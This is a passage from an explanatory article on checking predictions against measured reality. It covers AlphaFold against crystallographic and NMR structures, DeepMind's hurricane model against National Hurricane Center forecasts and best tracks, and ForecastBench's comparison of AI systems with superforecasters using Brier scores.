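*R* = Σ | *F*<sub>obs</sub> − *F*<sub>calc</sub> | / Σ *F*<sub>obs</sub>,

where the *F*s are the observed and calculated strengths of the scattered waves. A perfect model would score 0 and a random arrangement of atoms about 0.59. Researchers could push *R* down by adjusting the model to fit noise, so they set aside a small share of the spots, never use them in the fitting, and calculate a "free *R*" from those alone.

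In cryo-electron microscopy, researchers freeze the protein in a thin layer of ice and image many copies with an electron beam. Software works out which way each copy was facing and combines the images into a map. Parts of the protein that move appear blurred in the map.

NMR works on proteins in solution. In a strong magnetic field, the nuclei of a protein's atoms respond to radio waves at slightly different frequencies, depending on their surroundings. One kind of NMR experiment produces a peak for each pair of hydrogen atoms within about 5 Å of each other. Several hydrogens may share nearly the same frequency, so a researcher or a program has to decide which pair made each peak. Other software then searches for shapes that satisfy all the resulting distances. If enough of those decisions are wrong, the search can produce a tidy but incorrect structure.

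### When the NMR structure and the prediction disagreed

Two of AlphaFold 2's five lowest scores at CASP14 were for proteins that laboratories had measured by NMR. *The accuracy of protein structures in solution determined by AlphaFold and NMR* offers two explanations. The NMR structures may be poor, in which case AlphaFold was right more often than its scores indicate. Or AlphaFold, which learned from crystal structures, may be bad at predicting how proteins behave in solution. The GDT_TS scores can't distinguish between these explanations, because they measure only how closely a prediction matches the NMR structure.

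Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*, obtained the lists of peaks from the laboratories and tested both structures against them. They calculated recall, the share of peaks that a structure can explain, and precision, the share of close hydrogen pairs in the structure that have a peak to show for it. They combined the two in a single figure *F* (their harmonic mean) and rescaled it:

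DP = (*F* − *F*<sub>random</sub>) / (*F*<sub>ideal</sub> − *F*<sub>random</sub>).

A randomly coiled chain gets a DP of 0. The best score the data allow is 1, and accurate structures usually score above 0.6.

For part of a protein from the vaccinia virus, AlphaFold's GDT_TS was 90. Its best model scored a DP of 0.63, slightly above the 0.58 scored by the best of the laboratory's 20 NMR models. Although 54 peaks fitted only the NMR structure and 7 fitted only AlphaFold's, AlphaFold scored higher because the NMR models contained more close pairs of atoms with no peak to support them, mostly in how the side chains packed together. Both structures were probably about right, with AlphaFold's slightly better in the interior.

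For a luciferase, an enzyme that makes a small sea creature glow, AlphaFold's models fit the NMR data less well than the laboratory's did. AlphaFold's best DP was 0.58, while the laboratory's models all scored between 0.64 and 0.68. AlphaFold's prediction had a GDT_TS of 67. In the NMR structure, a helix from the start of the chain sits in the core of the protein, but AlphaFold put a helix from the end of the chain there, and there isn't room for both. A few peaks fit only AlphaFold's version, however. Huang and colleagues suggest that a small fraction of the molecules may take that shape at any moment, since other measurements show that this protein moves a lot.

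AlphaFold's worst score of the three, a GDT_TS of 47, was for a protein that cyanobacteria use to regulate biofilms. The laboratory's structure passed the archive's standard validation without any serious warning, and it agreed acceptably with residual dipolar couplings, which depend on the directions of chemical bonds. But its makers had used a different computer model to guide their assignment of the NMR peaks, and had kept only peaks with little ambiguity. Huang and colleagues reanalyzed the peaks using AlphaFold's model as the guide. According to *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures*, the revised structure agreed better with the dipolar couplings, and also did better on a check that compares how rigid a structure should be with how flexible the protein appears in the NMR data, which suggests that the low score was at least partly due to errors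 in the original laboratory structure.

Three proteins are too few to say which side is right more often. NMR structures still agree less well with predictions than other structures do, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that nobody fully understands why.

### A crystal structure that took a decade

Andrei Lupas, a biologist at the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen, was an assessor at CASP14. His laboratory had grown crystals of a microbial membrane protein and recorded their X-ray spots, but after about ten years it still could not find the phases. The protein became a CASP14 target. His team used AlphaFold 2's prediction as the starting model for molecular replacement and had the structure within about half an hour.

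The experts had no answer in this case, so AlphaFold did not disagree with them. The case is still good evidence that AlphaFold could do more than remember structures, because nobody had solved this one, so it could not have been leaked or used in training. The laboratory had recorded the diffraction spots years before AlphaFold 2 existed, and all earlier attempts to explain them had failed. A badly wrong prediction would also have failed to explain them.

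*AlphaFold two years on* describes crystal structures that researchers solved with AlphaFold's predictions after every starting model from the Protein Data Bank had failed. Some of these proteins had folds that nobody had seen before. Predictions have also helped correct structures that laboratories thought they had finished. At CASP16, an assessor compared the laboratories' structures and the predictions with the cryo-electron microscopy maps, and suggested possible improvements to three of the laboratories' structures.

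### When the prediction was wrong

After CASP14, some people argued that AlphaFold's predictions might be more accurate than the structures in the archive. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues tested this in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (2023), using 102 recent crystal structures and comparing both the predictions and the archived structures with density maps. Correlation with the map averaged 0.56 for the predictions and 0.86 for the archived structures.

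That gap exaggerates the predictions' errors. If a prediction has every detail right but bends slightly along its length, its far end won't line up with the map. When Terwilliger and colleagues smoothly bent each prediction towards the archived structure, the correlation rose to 0.67, so bending explains about a third of the gap. The archived structures also had an advantage because crystallographers had fitted them to data from the same crystals.

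For a more specific test, Terwilliger and colleagues moved each predicted side chain onto the archived backbone, so that errors elsewhere in the prediction would not affect the comparison. Among residues that AlphaFold had predicted with moderate or high confidence, 20% of side chains pointed in a clearly different direction from the archived version. For about a third of these, 7% of the total, the map showed that AlphaFold's version was very unlikely to fit as well as the archived one. For the rest, the map was not clear enough to rule out AlphaFold's version.

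In one protein, the map's density averaged 2.8 at the atoms of the archived side chain and 0.1 at the atoms of AlphaFold's predicted one, on a scale where the whole map averages 0. The uncertainty at any one point was about 0.8, and the side chain covered about four independent points, so the uncertainty of its average was about 0.8 / √4 = 0.4. The difference of 2.7 is nearly seven times that uncertainty. Terwilliger and colleagues put the probability that AlphaFold's version fits the map better at less than one in ten billion.

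AlphaFold gives each residue a confidence score, which is useful but far from a guarantee of accuracy. About 10% of the residues in the highest confidence band were more than 2 Å from their archived positions. The papers that first described these proteins mention 733 residues by name, presumably because they matter to how the protein works, and 7% of those had side chains incompatible with the experimental map, the same rate as elsewhere.

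### Whether the check is circular

Crystallographers now often use AlphaFold to find their phases. Phases strongly influence what a density map looks like, so a map made with AlphaFold's phases tends to resemble AlphaFold's prediction, even where the prediction is wrong. Such a map is therefore only partly independent evidence that the prediction is right.

Crystallographers knew about this bias long before AlphaFold, because any starting model can cause it. A wrong model can bias the map but doesn't affect the measured brightness of the spots, so crystallographers can use the spots to detect the bias. They can delete part of the model, recalculate the map, and see whether density for the missing atoms comes back. They can also check the free *R*, which is calculated from spots left out of the fitting.

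The maps that Terwilliger and colleagues used directly test how serious the bias is. The researchers made them with a tool, described in *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction*, that starts from AlphaFold's prediction and the X-ray data and alternates between building a model and predicting again. They made the maps without using the archived structures and kept only maps whose models had a free *R* of 0.30 or lower, so any leftover bias should have favoured AlphaFold. The maps still contradicted AlphaFold's original predictions in thousands of details, and where the maps were clear, they generally matched the archived structures.

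The NMR reanalysis had a similar safeguard. Huang and colleagues used AlphaFold to decide which hydrogens produced which peaks, so better agreement with the peaks would have proved little by itself. The flexibility check is more convincing because it depends on the frequencies of individual atoms and not on the assignment of peaks to pairs of hydrogens.

This defence depends on good data. Where a map is blurred, a researcher may accept AlphaFold's prediction because nothing in the map contradicts it, and the archive will then record the prediction as a measurement. In those regions, a match between AlphaFold and the published structure is therefore weak evidence that either is correct, and later systems trained on the archive would share any mistakes.

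### One molecule, several shapes

Proteins move, but a crystal holds them in one arrangement, usually at a low temperature and packed against their neighbours. So when an AlphaFold prediction doesn't match a crystal structure, someone can always object that it matches another shape the protein takes.

Terwilliger and colleagues estimated how much this could explain by comparing 926 pairs of crystal structures, each pair showing the same protein packed in two different ways.

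| | Same protein in two different crystals | AlphaFold against the crystal structure |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) difference in the backbone | 0.6 Å | 1.0 Å |
| Side chains that clearly differ | 6% | 20% |
| Side chains incompatible with the map | 2% | 7% |

A good part of the mismatch must have a cause other than flexibility, because flexibility alone should make the two columns look about the same, and they don't. The tested version of AlphaFold took no account of drugs, metal ions or other molecules bound to the protein in the crystal, so some of the remaining mismatch may not be prediction error.

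The comparison with other crystals is compatible with the idea that predictions have reached the limit of experiment, although the two seem to conflict. GDT_TS, the score behind that idea, ignores side chains and does not penalize errors below 1 Å. Kryshtafovych and colleagues also assessed the best submitted prediction for each protein, while Terwilliger and colleagues tested only AlphaFold 2.

The objection can be right in individual cases. One of the 102 predictions did not match the map at two neighbouring residues, but the density there was faint and had a break in it, which suggests that this part of the chain takes several positions. AlphaFold could have predicted one of the less common positions. The luciferase's misplaced helix may be another example. AlphaFold 2 usually outputs a single shape, and *NMR Spectroscopy for the Validation of AlphaFold2 Structures* lists proteins with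 several stable structures among the things it cannot model.

The objection can make a prediction very hard to refute. CASP16 included ten targets with more than one known shape, and the assessors counted five as partial successes. They also had to allow that a submitted shape might be real but not yet observed in any laboratory. A protein like this has no single shape, though it usually has one in a particular crystal. The fair test of a set of shapes is whether together they would produce the data the instruments recorded.

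CASP16 tested predictions for a short, flexible link between two parts of a bacterial protein. Groups could submit up to 1,000 shapes, with an estimate of how common each one was. The assessors calculated what each set would produce in two experiments, X-ray scattering and residual dipolar couplings, and compared the results with the real measurements. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both, and those that best matched the X-ray data did not rank highly on the other measurement. The assessors don't know how much of the mismatch comes from the predictions and how much from uncertainty in the measurements.

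## Weather and hurricane forecasts: predictions compared with what happened

Forecasters can check a hurricane forecast within a few days, once the storm has moved. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC), which issues the official US forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific, scores its forecasters after every season, along with the computer models they consult. In 2025 those models included AI systems for the first time. One of them, from Google DeepMind, predicted the paths of Atlantic storms up to four days ahead more accurately than the forecasters did.

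Forecasters had long relied on physics-based models, which use supercomputers to solve the equations for the atmosphere's motion and heat. AI weather models instead learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) produced a single forecast, while its GenCast (2024) produced an ensemble, a set of differing forecasts that reflects uncertainty about future weather. DeMaria (2024) evaluated early AI models using the National Hurricane Center's scoring procedure. Google keeps GraphCast and GenCast available for research and benchmarking but recommends a newer model, WeatherNext 2, for new projects.

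### How the Hurricane Center scores a forecast

Every six hours during a storm, NHC predicts the position of the storm's centre and its maximum wind speed for eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the season, NHC compares these predictions with the "best track", its own reconstruction of the storm's path and strength. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, define the track error as the distance between the predicted and best-track positions, and the intensity error as the absolute difference between the predicted and best-track wind speeds.

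Some storms are easier to predict than others, so NHC also compares each error with the error of a simple baseline. For tracks, the baseline is a formula that uses the storm's current motion and the paths of past storms, but nothing about the present state of the atmosphere. If the baseline's error is *e*<sub>b</sub> and the forecast's error is *e*<sub>f</sub>,

skill (%) = 100 × (*e*<sub>b</sub> − *e*<sub>f</sub>) / *e*<sub>b</sub>.

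In 2025, official two-day forecasts of Atlantic storm positions were off by an average of 49.2 nautical miles (a nautical mile is 1.85 km), and those from DeepMind's model were off by 41.4. The baseline's average error was 191.0 nautical miles. Skill, the percentage reduction in error relative to the baseline, was therefore 74% for the official forecasts and 78% for DeepMind's model.

Comparing forecasts with a baseline can show that forecasters improved even when their raw errors grew. In 2025 the official five-day intensity error in the Atlantic was 50% above its average for the previous five years. But the storms were much harder to predict than usual, so the baseline's error was 90% above its own average. The forecasters' skill relative to the baseline rose from 32% to 46%.

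NHC also tries to score only model forecasts that forecasters could have seen in time. The noon run of the Global Forecast System (GFS), the main US global model, finishes about an hour after NHC's noon forecast comes out, so NHC takes the previous run, adjusts it to match the storm's current position and strength, and scores the adjusted version.

A comparison includes only the cases that every model predicted, so a model can't improve its average by having no forecast for a hard storm, but it isn't penalized for the missing forecast either. DeepMind's paper on its hurricane model, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (*Nature*, August 2026), uses a similar rule. A referee complained in the accompanying *Peer Review File* (2026) that this rule favours cautious models, which miss many storms but predict a few very well, and asked to see how often each model detected a storm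 at all.

### The 2025 season

The table shows average Atlantic track errors in nautical miles. ECMWF is the global physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and HAFS-A is a US regional model built for hurricanes.

| Hours ahead | NHC official | DeepMind | ECMWF | GFS | HAFS-A | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 22.4 | 26.8 | 27.4 | 193 |
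| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 37.8 | 46.0 | 45.1 | 170 |
| 36 | 41.9 | 34.8 | 53.0 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 155 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 65.2 | 78.9 | 71.9 | 135 |
| 60 | 62.2 | 50.8 | 83.6 | 96.7 | 87.2 | 117 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 102.7 | 128.6 | 107.1 | 103 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 126.2 | 221.3 | 145.3 | 78 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 174.5 | 362.3 | 180.2 | 59 |

DeepMind's error at three days was 18% smaller than the official forecast's, though Cangialosi and colleagues describe its lead as slight. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) puts the gain over earlier models at about a day, meaning that its three-day forecasts are as good as their two-day ones. The 2025 figures support this for ECMWF's physics model, whose error was 65.2 miles at two days, compared with 66.5 miles for DeepMind's at three. The gain over NHC's forecasters was smaller, roughly 9 to 13 hours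 for forecasts two to three days ahead.

Intensity was close to a draw. These are the average errors in knots:

| Hours ahead | NHC official | DeepMind | ECMWF | GFS | HAFS-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 9.2 | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| 24 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 14.8 | 12.8 | 10.7 |
| 36 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 19.6 | 16.8 | 13.9 |
| 48 | 13.1 | 12.3 | 24.3 | 20.2 | 15.5 |
| 60 | 14.1 | 13.5 | 28.1 | 23.1 | 16.3 |
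| 72 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 29.6 | 25.8 | 16.2 |
| 96 | 17.2 | 17.3 | 32.2 | 30.5 | 20.6 |
| 120 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 35.3 | 32.2 | 21.8 |

Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) credits DeepMind with the best intensity forecasts for most periods. In NHC's figures, its forecasts were more accurate than the official forecast at only three of the eight lead times.

These averages rest on less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. The 103 three-day forecasts came from about 11 storms, and two forecasts issued six hours apart for the same storm usually have similar errors. NHC's 3% lead at five days could easily be luck. DeepMind's lead at two and three days is more convincing, partly because its model also had smaller track errors than the official forecast in the eastern Pacific. Its errors there were smaller from 36 hours onward, and 22% smaller at five days,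 but the official intensity forecasts were better at every lead time.

NHC forecasters consult models before they issue the official forecast, so it isn't the opinion of an unaided expert. They started using AI models, including DeepMind's, in late June 2025. Copying DeepMind's track would have given them smaller errors at most lead times, but they had no way of knowing that in June.

NHC's forecasters knew how to handle a bad model in 2025. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reports that, in preliminary figures, the five-day error of the GFS was the highest in 20 years. NHC relies heavily on the GFS, so a bad season for the model usually means a bad one for NHC, but NHC's track errors that year were below their five-year averages.

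Average error also doesn't measure how steady a forecast is from one update to the next, which forecasters care about. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, explains that NHC deliberately gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. A model may move its predicted landfall back and forth every six hours, but officials can't order, cancel and reorder an evacuation that often. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track errors were much smaller than NHC's, although its early forecasts jumped around far more. Track errors measure only accuracy, so they don't settle whether DeepMind's forecasts were more useful.

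### The 2026 season and the models in use

The 2026 figures are preliminary. According to Lowry, up to 6 September DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors of any publicly available guidance across the Atlantic and the Pacific, and beat the official forecast by as much as 30% at five days. It roughly matched the official forecast on intensity. The best intensity forecasts came from HCCA, a consensus that weights several models by their past performance and corrects their usual biases.

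The Atlantic added little to this record. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts ten named storms there and only one hurricane, Isaias, which hit the Florida Panhandle near Destin on 9 October. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first predicted a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Panhandle from the start. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) found that the main physics-based ensembles also predicted landfall at least a day too late. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours.

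Weather services now run several AI models alongside their physics models. ECMWF launched its AI ensemble in July 2025, and the US National Weather Service followed that December with one based on the GFS. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that NHC uses AI models from both organisations and DeepMind's, which it added to some of its consensus aids in 2026. Dan Brown, NHC's head of forecasting operations, said individual models can "wildly flip their tracks or intensity projections from cycle to cycle", so specialists still have to decide which ones to trust.

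Comparisons between the National Hurricane Center's forecasts and DeepMind's become harder to interpret each year. If the center's next set of track errors matches DeepMind's, its forecasters may have improved on their own, or they may have learned to follow DeepMind's forecasts.

### What counts as what happened

Weather stations and ocean buoys provide the most direct record. A thermometer reading doesn't depend on any forecasting model, but it describes only one spot, and hurricanes spend most of their time over water, where there are few instruments.

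Researchers often score global forecasts against a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model. The model fills in places and times that nobody observed. ECMWF's ERA5 is the best-known reanalysis. AI developers also train their models on it, which is a problem when those models are then scored against it.

Suppose a hurricane's strongest winds were 120 knots, but the reanalysis shows 80 because its grid is too coarse to capture the core of the storm. An AI model trained on the reanalysis predicts 80, and a physics model predicts 100. If researchers score both against the reanalysis, the AI model is exactly right and the physics model is off by 20 knots. Compared with the real storm, the AI model is off by 40 knots and the physics model by 20. The AI model scores better against the reanalysis because it learned the reanalysis's errors, just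 as a system can gain an advantage by learning the errors in expert labels.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compares AI forecasts with both gridded data and IBTrACS, a worldwide archive of best tracks. It tests two versions of GenCast, one trained only on ERA5 and the other trained further on the starting conditions of ECMWF's operational forecasts. Comparing the two versions can indicate whether ERA5's biases persist after the extra training, but it can't isolate the effect of that training because the versions are tested on different storms.

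AI models also depend on physics models for their starting point. Each forecast begins with a description of the current atmosphere, which weather services produce with the help of a physics model. DeepMind's method predicts hurricane tracks better, but it uses information that physics models helped to produce, so its success doesn't show that weather services could switch those models off.

### How independent the best track is

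Like the protein coordinates used at CASP, a best track is a reconstruction from measurements. After a storm, specialists review evidence such as satellite images and readings from aircraft that flew into it. They also smooth the track by judgement, removing wobbles too brief to show up in a record with one entry every six hours. The best track may therefore place a hurricane five to ten miles or more from the known position of its eye at that moment. DeepMind's 12-hour lead of 0.8 miles over NHC is tiny compared with that difference, though its lead grows to 15 miles at three days.

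The National Hurricane Center (NHC) scores its forecasts against best tracks that it produces itself, so it keeps the record in a dispute to which it is a party. It has little room to favour its own forecasts of a hurricane's position, because satellites usually show where the centre is. Maximum wind speed often takes more judgement, because aircraft may have missed the strongest winds or not flown at all. Data on how far a storm's winds extend are often too sparse for a full evaluation, as Cangialosi and colleagues acknowledge.

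The record of what happened is least independent of the forecaster for forecasts of whether a storm will form. NHC publishes the probability that a patch of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone, then counts the cyclone as formed when it first appears in NHC's own best track.

If NHC's control of the record favoured its own forecasters, the AI model's true advantage in track forecasts would be larger than the published one, so such a bias can't explain that advantage. It could matter more for intensity, where the model and the forecasters performed about equally well and the record depends more on judgement.

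Google DeepMind trained its model on best-track records of nearly 5,000 past storms, taken from the IBTrACS archive, as well as on global weather data. If specialists tend to overestimate or underestimate storm strength from certain satellite images, the model can learn the same error and score better against the best track for repeating it. A physics model doesn't learn from those records in this way. The referees also worried about storms far from the United States, where the records are poorer. One asked DeepMind to discuss its reliance on wind speeds from US agencies, and whether patterns learned from the well-observed Atlantic might cause errors in the model's Indian Ocean forecasts.

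Two of the four people who wrote NHC's report, Cangialosi and Martinez, also co-wrote DeepMind's paper. So did James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who compiled the preliminary 2026 figures, and Wallace Hogsett, whose company carried out the Isaias analysis. Few people know enough about hurricane verification to do this work, so DeepMind had good reason to recruit them. The overlap is less troubling than it would be if the scores were matters of opinion, because anyone with the forecasts and the best tracks can recalculate the distances.

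### Average errors and extreme storms

A low average error can hide bad forecasts of the most dangerous storms. In 2025 about 10% of NHC's Atlantic forecasts involved rapid intensification, in which a storm's maximum winds increase by at least 30 knots within 24 hours. At that rate, a hypothetical model with an average error of 8 knots on ordinary cases and 40 knots on rapid intensification would have an overall average error of 11.2 knots. A second model, with errors of 10 and 25 knots, would average 11.5. Most people living on a coast would rather have the second model, even though its overall average is slightly worse.

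ECMWF's AI forecasts are a real example of this problem. They have predicted hurricane tracks very well, but Lowry describes their intensity forecasts as worse than a simple estimate from past storms. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* helps explain this difference. Researchers gave a model extra training over several forecast steps in a row, as ECMWF does for its operational AI model. The tracks improved greatly, but the predicted storms were far too weak. A version given extra training without the multi-step part kept most of the track improvement and predicted intensity much better.

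A likely reason is that blurring a storm can reduce the average error. Suppose a hurricane with 100-knot winds is equally likely to be in either of two places, and the place it misses will have 20-knot winds. Forecasting 60 knots for both places gives the smallest expected squared error. That forecast is wrong for both places wherever the storm goes, and it doesn't show a hurricane, because hurricane-force winds start at 64 knots.

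ECMWF has developed a second AI system that learns the errors the first one makes in a storm's intensity and corrects the forecast. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* reports that on 2025 storms left out of the training, the corrected forecasts performed about as well as the leading systems. Lowry notes that the correction cut the intensity error to about a third, but that it doesn't yet apply to the ensembles, which forecasters find more useful.

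The 2025 Atlantic season was a hard test of forecasting extremes, with three hurricanes in Category 5, the strongest class. Only 2005 had more. The strongest evidence for human forecasters comes from cases of rapid intensification, where official Atlantic forecasts over 2023–2025 had smaller errors than the models at almost every lead time. But forecasters had access to DeepMind's model only in 2025, so the three-year result is little evidence of how they compare with it.

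Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica as a Category 5 storm in October 2025, is a closer comparison. In *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season to End with Seasonal Activity Predicted Ranges* (ECO Magazine, 2025), Michael Brennan, director of the National Hurricane Center (NHC), said that the official intensity forecasts beat every model at nearly every lead time. Google DeepMind writes that its model helped NHC by predicting the storm's rapid strengthening and landfall. Both accounts may be right, because a forecaster can use a model's prediction and still improve on it. Melissa and the other Category 5 storms of 2025 don't show how an AI model would handle a hurricane stronger than any in its training data.

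Scoring only the extreme events that happened would reward a forecaster who predicted rapid intensification for every storm, since that forecaster would never miss a case. NHC avoids this with the critical success index, which divides correct predictions of rapid intensification by the number of times it was predicted, observed or both. If a forecaster catches 6 of 10 cases and raises 5 false alarms, the index is 6 / 15, or 0.4. A forecaster who predicts it 100 times and catches all 10 cases gets 0.1.

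Larger ensembles can help with rare events. DeepMind expanded its ensemble from 50 forecasts to 1,000 in 2026. If the model gives an outcome a 1% chance, there is about a 60% probability that none of 50 independent forecasts will include it, but about ten of 1,000 should. The larger ensemble estimates the model's own probability more precisely, but that probability may still be wrong.

### Scoring a probability

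If 300 of 1,000 forecasts bring hurricane-force winds to a town, the ensemble gives a 30% chance. The usual score for such a forecast is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, averaged over *N* events:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*<sub>i</sub> − *o*<sub>i</sub>)².

A perfect forecaster has a Brier score of 0, and someone who always says 50% has a score of 0.25. ForecastBench, a test of how well AI systems predict future events, also uses the Brier score.

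Squaring the difference matters because, with the plain difference, forecasters would score better by claiming more certainty than they have. If a forecaster knows that rain has an 80% chance, an honest forecast of 80% would have an expected score of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The forecaster could improve this to 0.20 by saying 100%.

With the Brier score, exaggeration doesn't pay. If the true probability is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

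*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term on the right comes from the event's uncertainty, which the forecaster can't change. The second is smallest when *p* equals *q*. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by giving a probability other than the one they believe, and strictly proper if every other probability makes it worse, as is true of the Brier score.

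For wind speed and other quantities that can take many values, researchers often use the continuous ranked probability score. It adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, scoring the forecast chance that the wind stays below 60 knots, below 61 knots and so on. DeepMind trained its hurricane model to minimize a version of this score, which favors producing several distinct storms over one blurred storm.

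A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. NHC's two-day forecasts of storm formation in the Atlantic in 2025 were generally well calibrated, but in its seven-day forecasts, disturbances given a 10–30% chance developed more often than predicted. A forecaster who gave every disturbance the long-run average chance would also be well calibrated, but wouldn't help anyone decide which one to watch. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

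### What one event can show

On days when the true chance of rain is 80%, the first forecaster, who says 80%, has an expected Brier score of 0.16. A second forecaster who says 60% on those days has an expected score of 0.16 + 0.2² = 0.20.

On a wet day, the first forecaster scores 0.04 and the second 0.16 (lower is better), so the first leads by 0.12. On a dry day, the first scores 0.64 and the second 0.36, so the second leads by 0.28. The second is the worse forecaster but scores better on dry days, which are one in five, and by a larger margin than the first does on wet days.

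Over many days the first forecaster's average lead is 0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.04. The daily lead has a standard deviation of 0.16, so after *n* independent days the standard error of the average is 0.16 / √*n*. The expected lead reaches two standard errors when √*n* = 8, which takes 64 days. Even then, the observed lead will fall below two standard errors about half the time by chance. It takes about 125 days to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

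The days also have to be independent. Sixty-four forecasts made during one long wet spell, or for a single hurricane, would be much weaker evidence. NHC made 664 forecasts of storm formation in the Atlantic in 2025, but many concern the same disturbance because it updates them every six hours.

Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain and another gives 60%. A dry day doubles the odds in favour of the second forecaster, because it had a 40% chance under that forecast and only 20% under the first. A wet day raises the odds in favour of the first forecaster by a third. A single event can refute a forecast outright only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

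The same reasoning applies to the cone that NHC draws around a hurricane's predicted path. NHC sizes the cone's circles so that two-thirds of its official forecast errors from the previous five years would fall inside them. For five-day Atlantic forecasts in 2026, the circle has a radius of 200 nautical miles. If forecasts remain as accurate as they have been, the storm's centre should fall outside that circle about one time in three, so a town just beyond the edge is not necessarily safe.

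A single storm can be strong evidence against a forecast that gave the actual outcome almost no chance. Isaias is strong evidence against the physics-based ensembles if hardly any of their forecasts predicted landfall near Destin on 9 October. If a tenth of them did, the evidence is much weaker, even though their average forecast was too far west and a day late.

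## ForecastBench: have AI systems caught up with the best human forecasters?

The National Hurricane Center and DeepMind's model forecast the same storms, so their errors can be compared directly. It is harder to compare AI systems with the best human forecasters on politics, economics and other world events. In ForecastBench, the best-known comparison, the humans answered questions in July 2024, and today's AI systems have answered different ones.

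The human forecasters were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* claimed that AI systems had reached their level. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, responded two weeks later with *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within days in *Not So Fast*. Events should eventually answer nearly every question on the benchmark, but they haven't ended this dispute.

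### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark made only of questions about the future, because a model can't have learned those answers in training. Every two weeks, AI systems get a new set of questions, currently 500, and give a probability for each.

Half of the questions are dataset questions. Software writes these by filling in templates from regularly updated sources such as Yahoo! Finance, Wikipedia and ACLED, a database of political violence and protest. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual over a 30-day period. In the original design, each dataset question had eight deadlines, from a week to ten years away. The other half are market questions, which come from four platforms where people bet on events or submit probabilities: Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative.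 One asked whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

Every night, software collects new outcomes and updates the scores. The basic measure is the Brier score (lower is better). But some questions are easier to forecast than others, and the forecasters on ForecastBench don't all answer the same ones.

ForecastBench therefore adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the Brier score of the platform's own price from the forecaster's. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer, gives the superforecasters' figures for the 57 market questions from 2024 that had resolved by August 2026. Their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market price's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173, which means they beat the market.

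Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates each question's difficulty from how well different forecasters did on it. Suppose superforecasters beat an old AI model by 0.03 on the 2024 questions, and a new AI model beats the same old one by 0.03 on the 2026 questions. The superforecasters and the new AI model would then get equal difficulty-adjusted scores, although they never answered the same question.

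This works only if the old model is as good in 2026 as it was in 2024, but its knowledge of the world has gone out of date. If that made its 2026 forecasts worse by 0.01, the new model would really lead the 2024 version by 0.02 and would still be 0.01 behind the superforecasters. The Institute reduces this problem by dropping models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past the end of their training data.

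### From a clear gap to likely parity

In ForecastBench's first results, superforecasters beat every AI model (p < 0.001). *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported an adjusted score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, where lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so superforecasters achieved 68% of the possible improvement over that baseline and GPT-4.5 achieved 60%.

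The Institute extended the trend in a straight line to estimate when the best AI system would match the best human forecasters. It repeated the estimate twice, in Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* and Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*.

| Date of estimate | Superforecasters' lead (Brier score) | Projected date of parity | 95% confidence interval |
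|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 0.020 | November 2026 | December 2025 – January 2028 |
| January 2026 | 0.017 | November 2026 | January 2026 – November 2027 |
| March 2026 | 0.017 | March 2027 | February 2026 – January 2028 |

In March the Institute also began publishing a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The index ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score, but a trend that is linear in one is not linear in the other, so switching to the index moved the projected date by another two months, to May 2027. The intervals are about two years wide, and even they assume that progress is linear.

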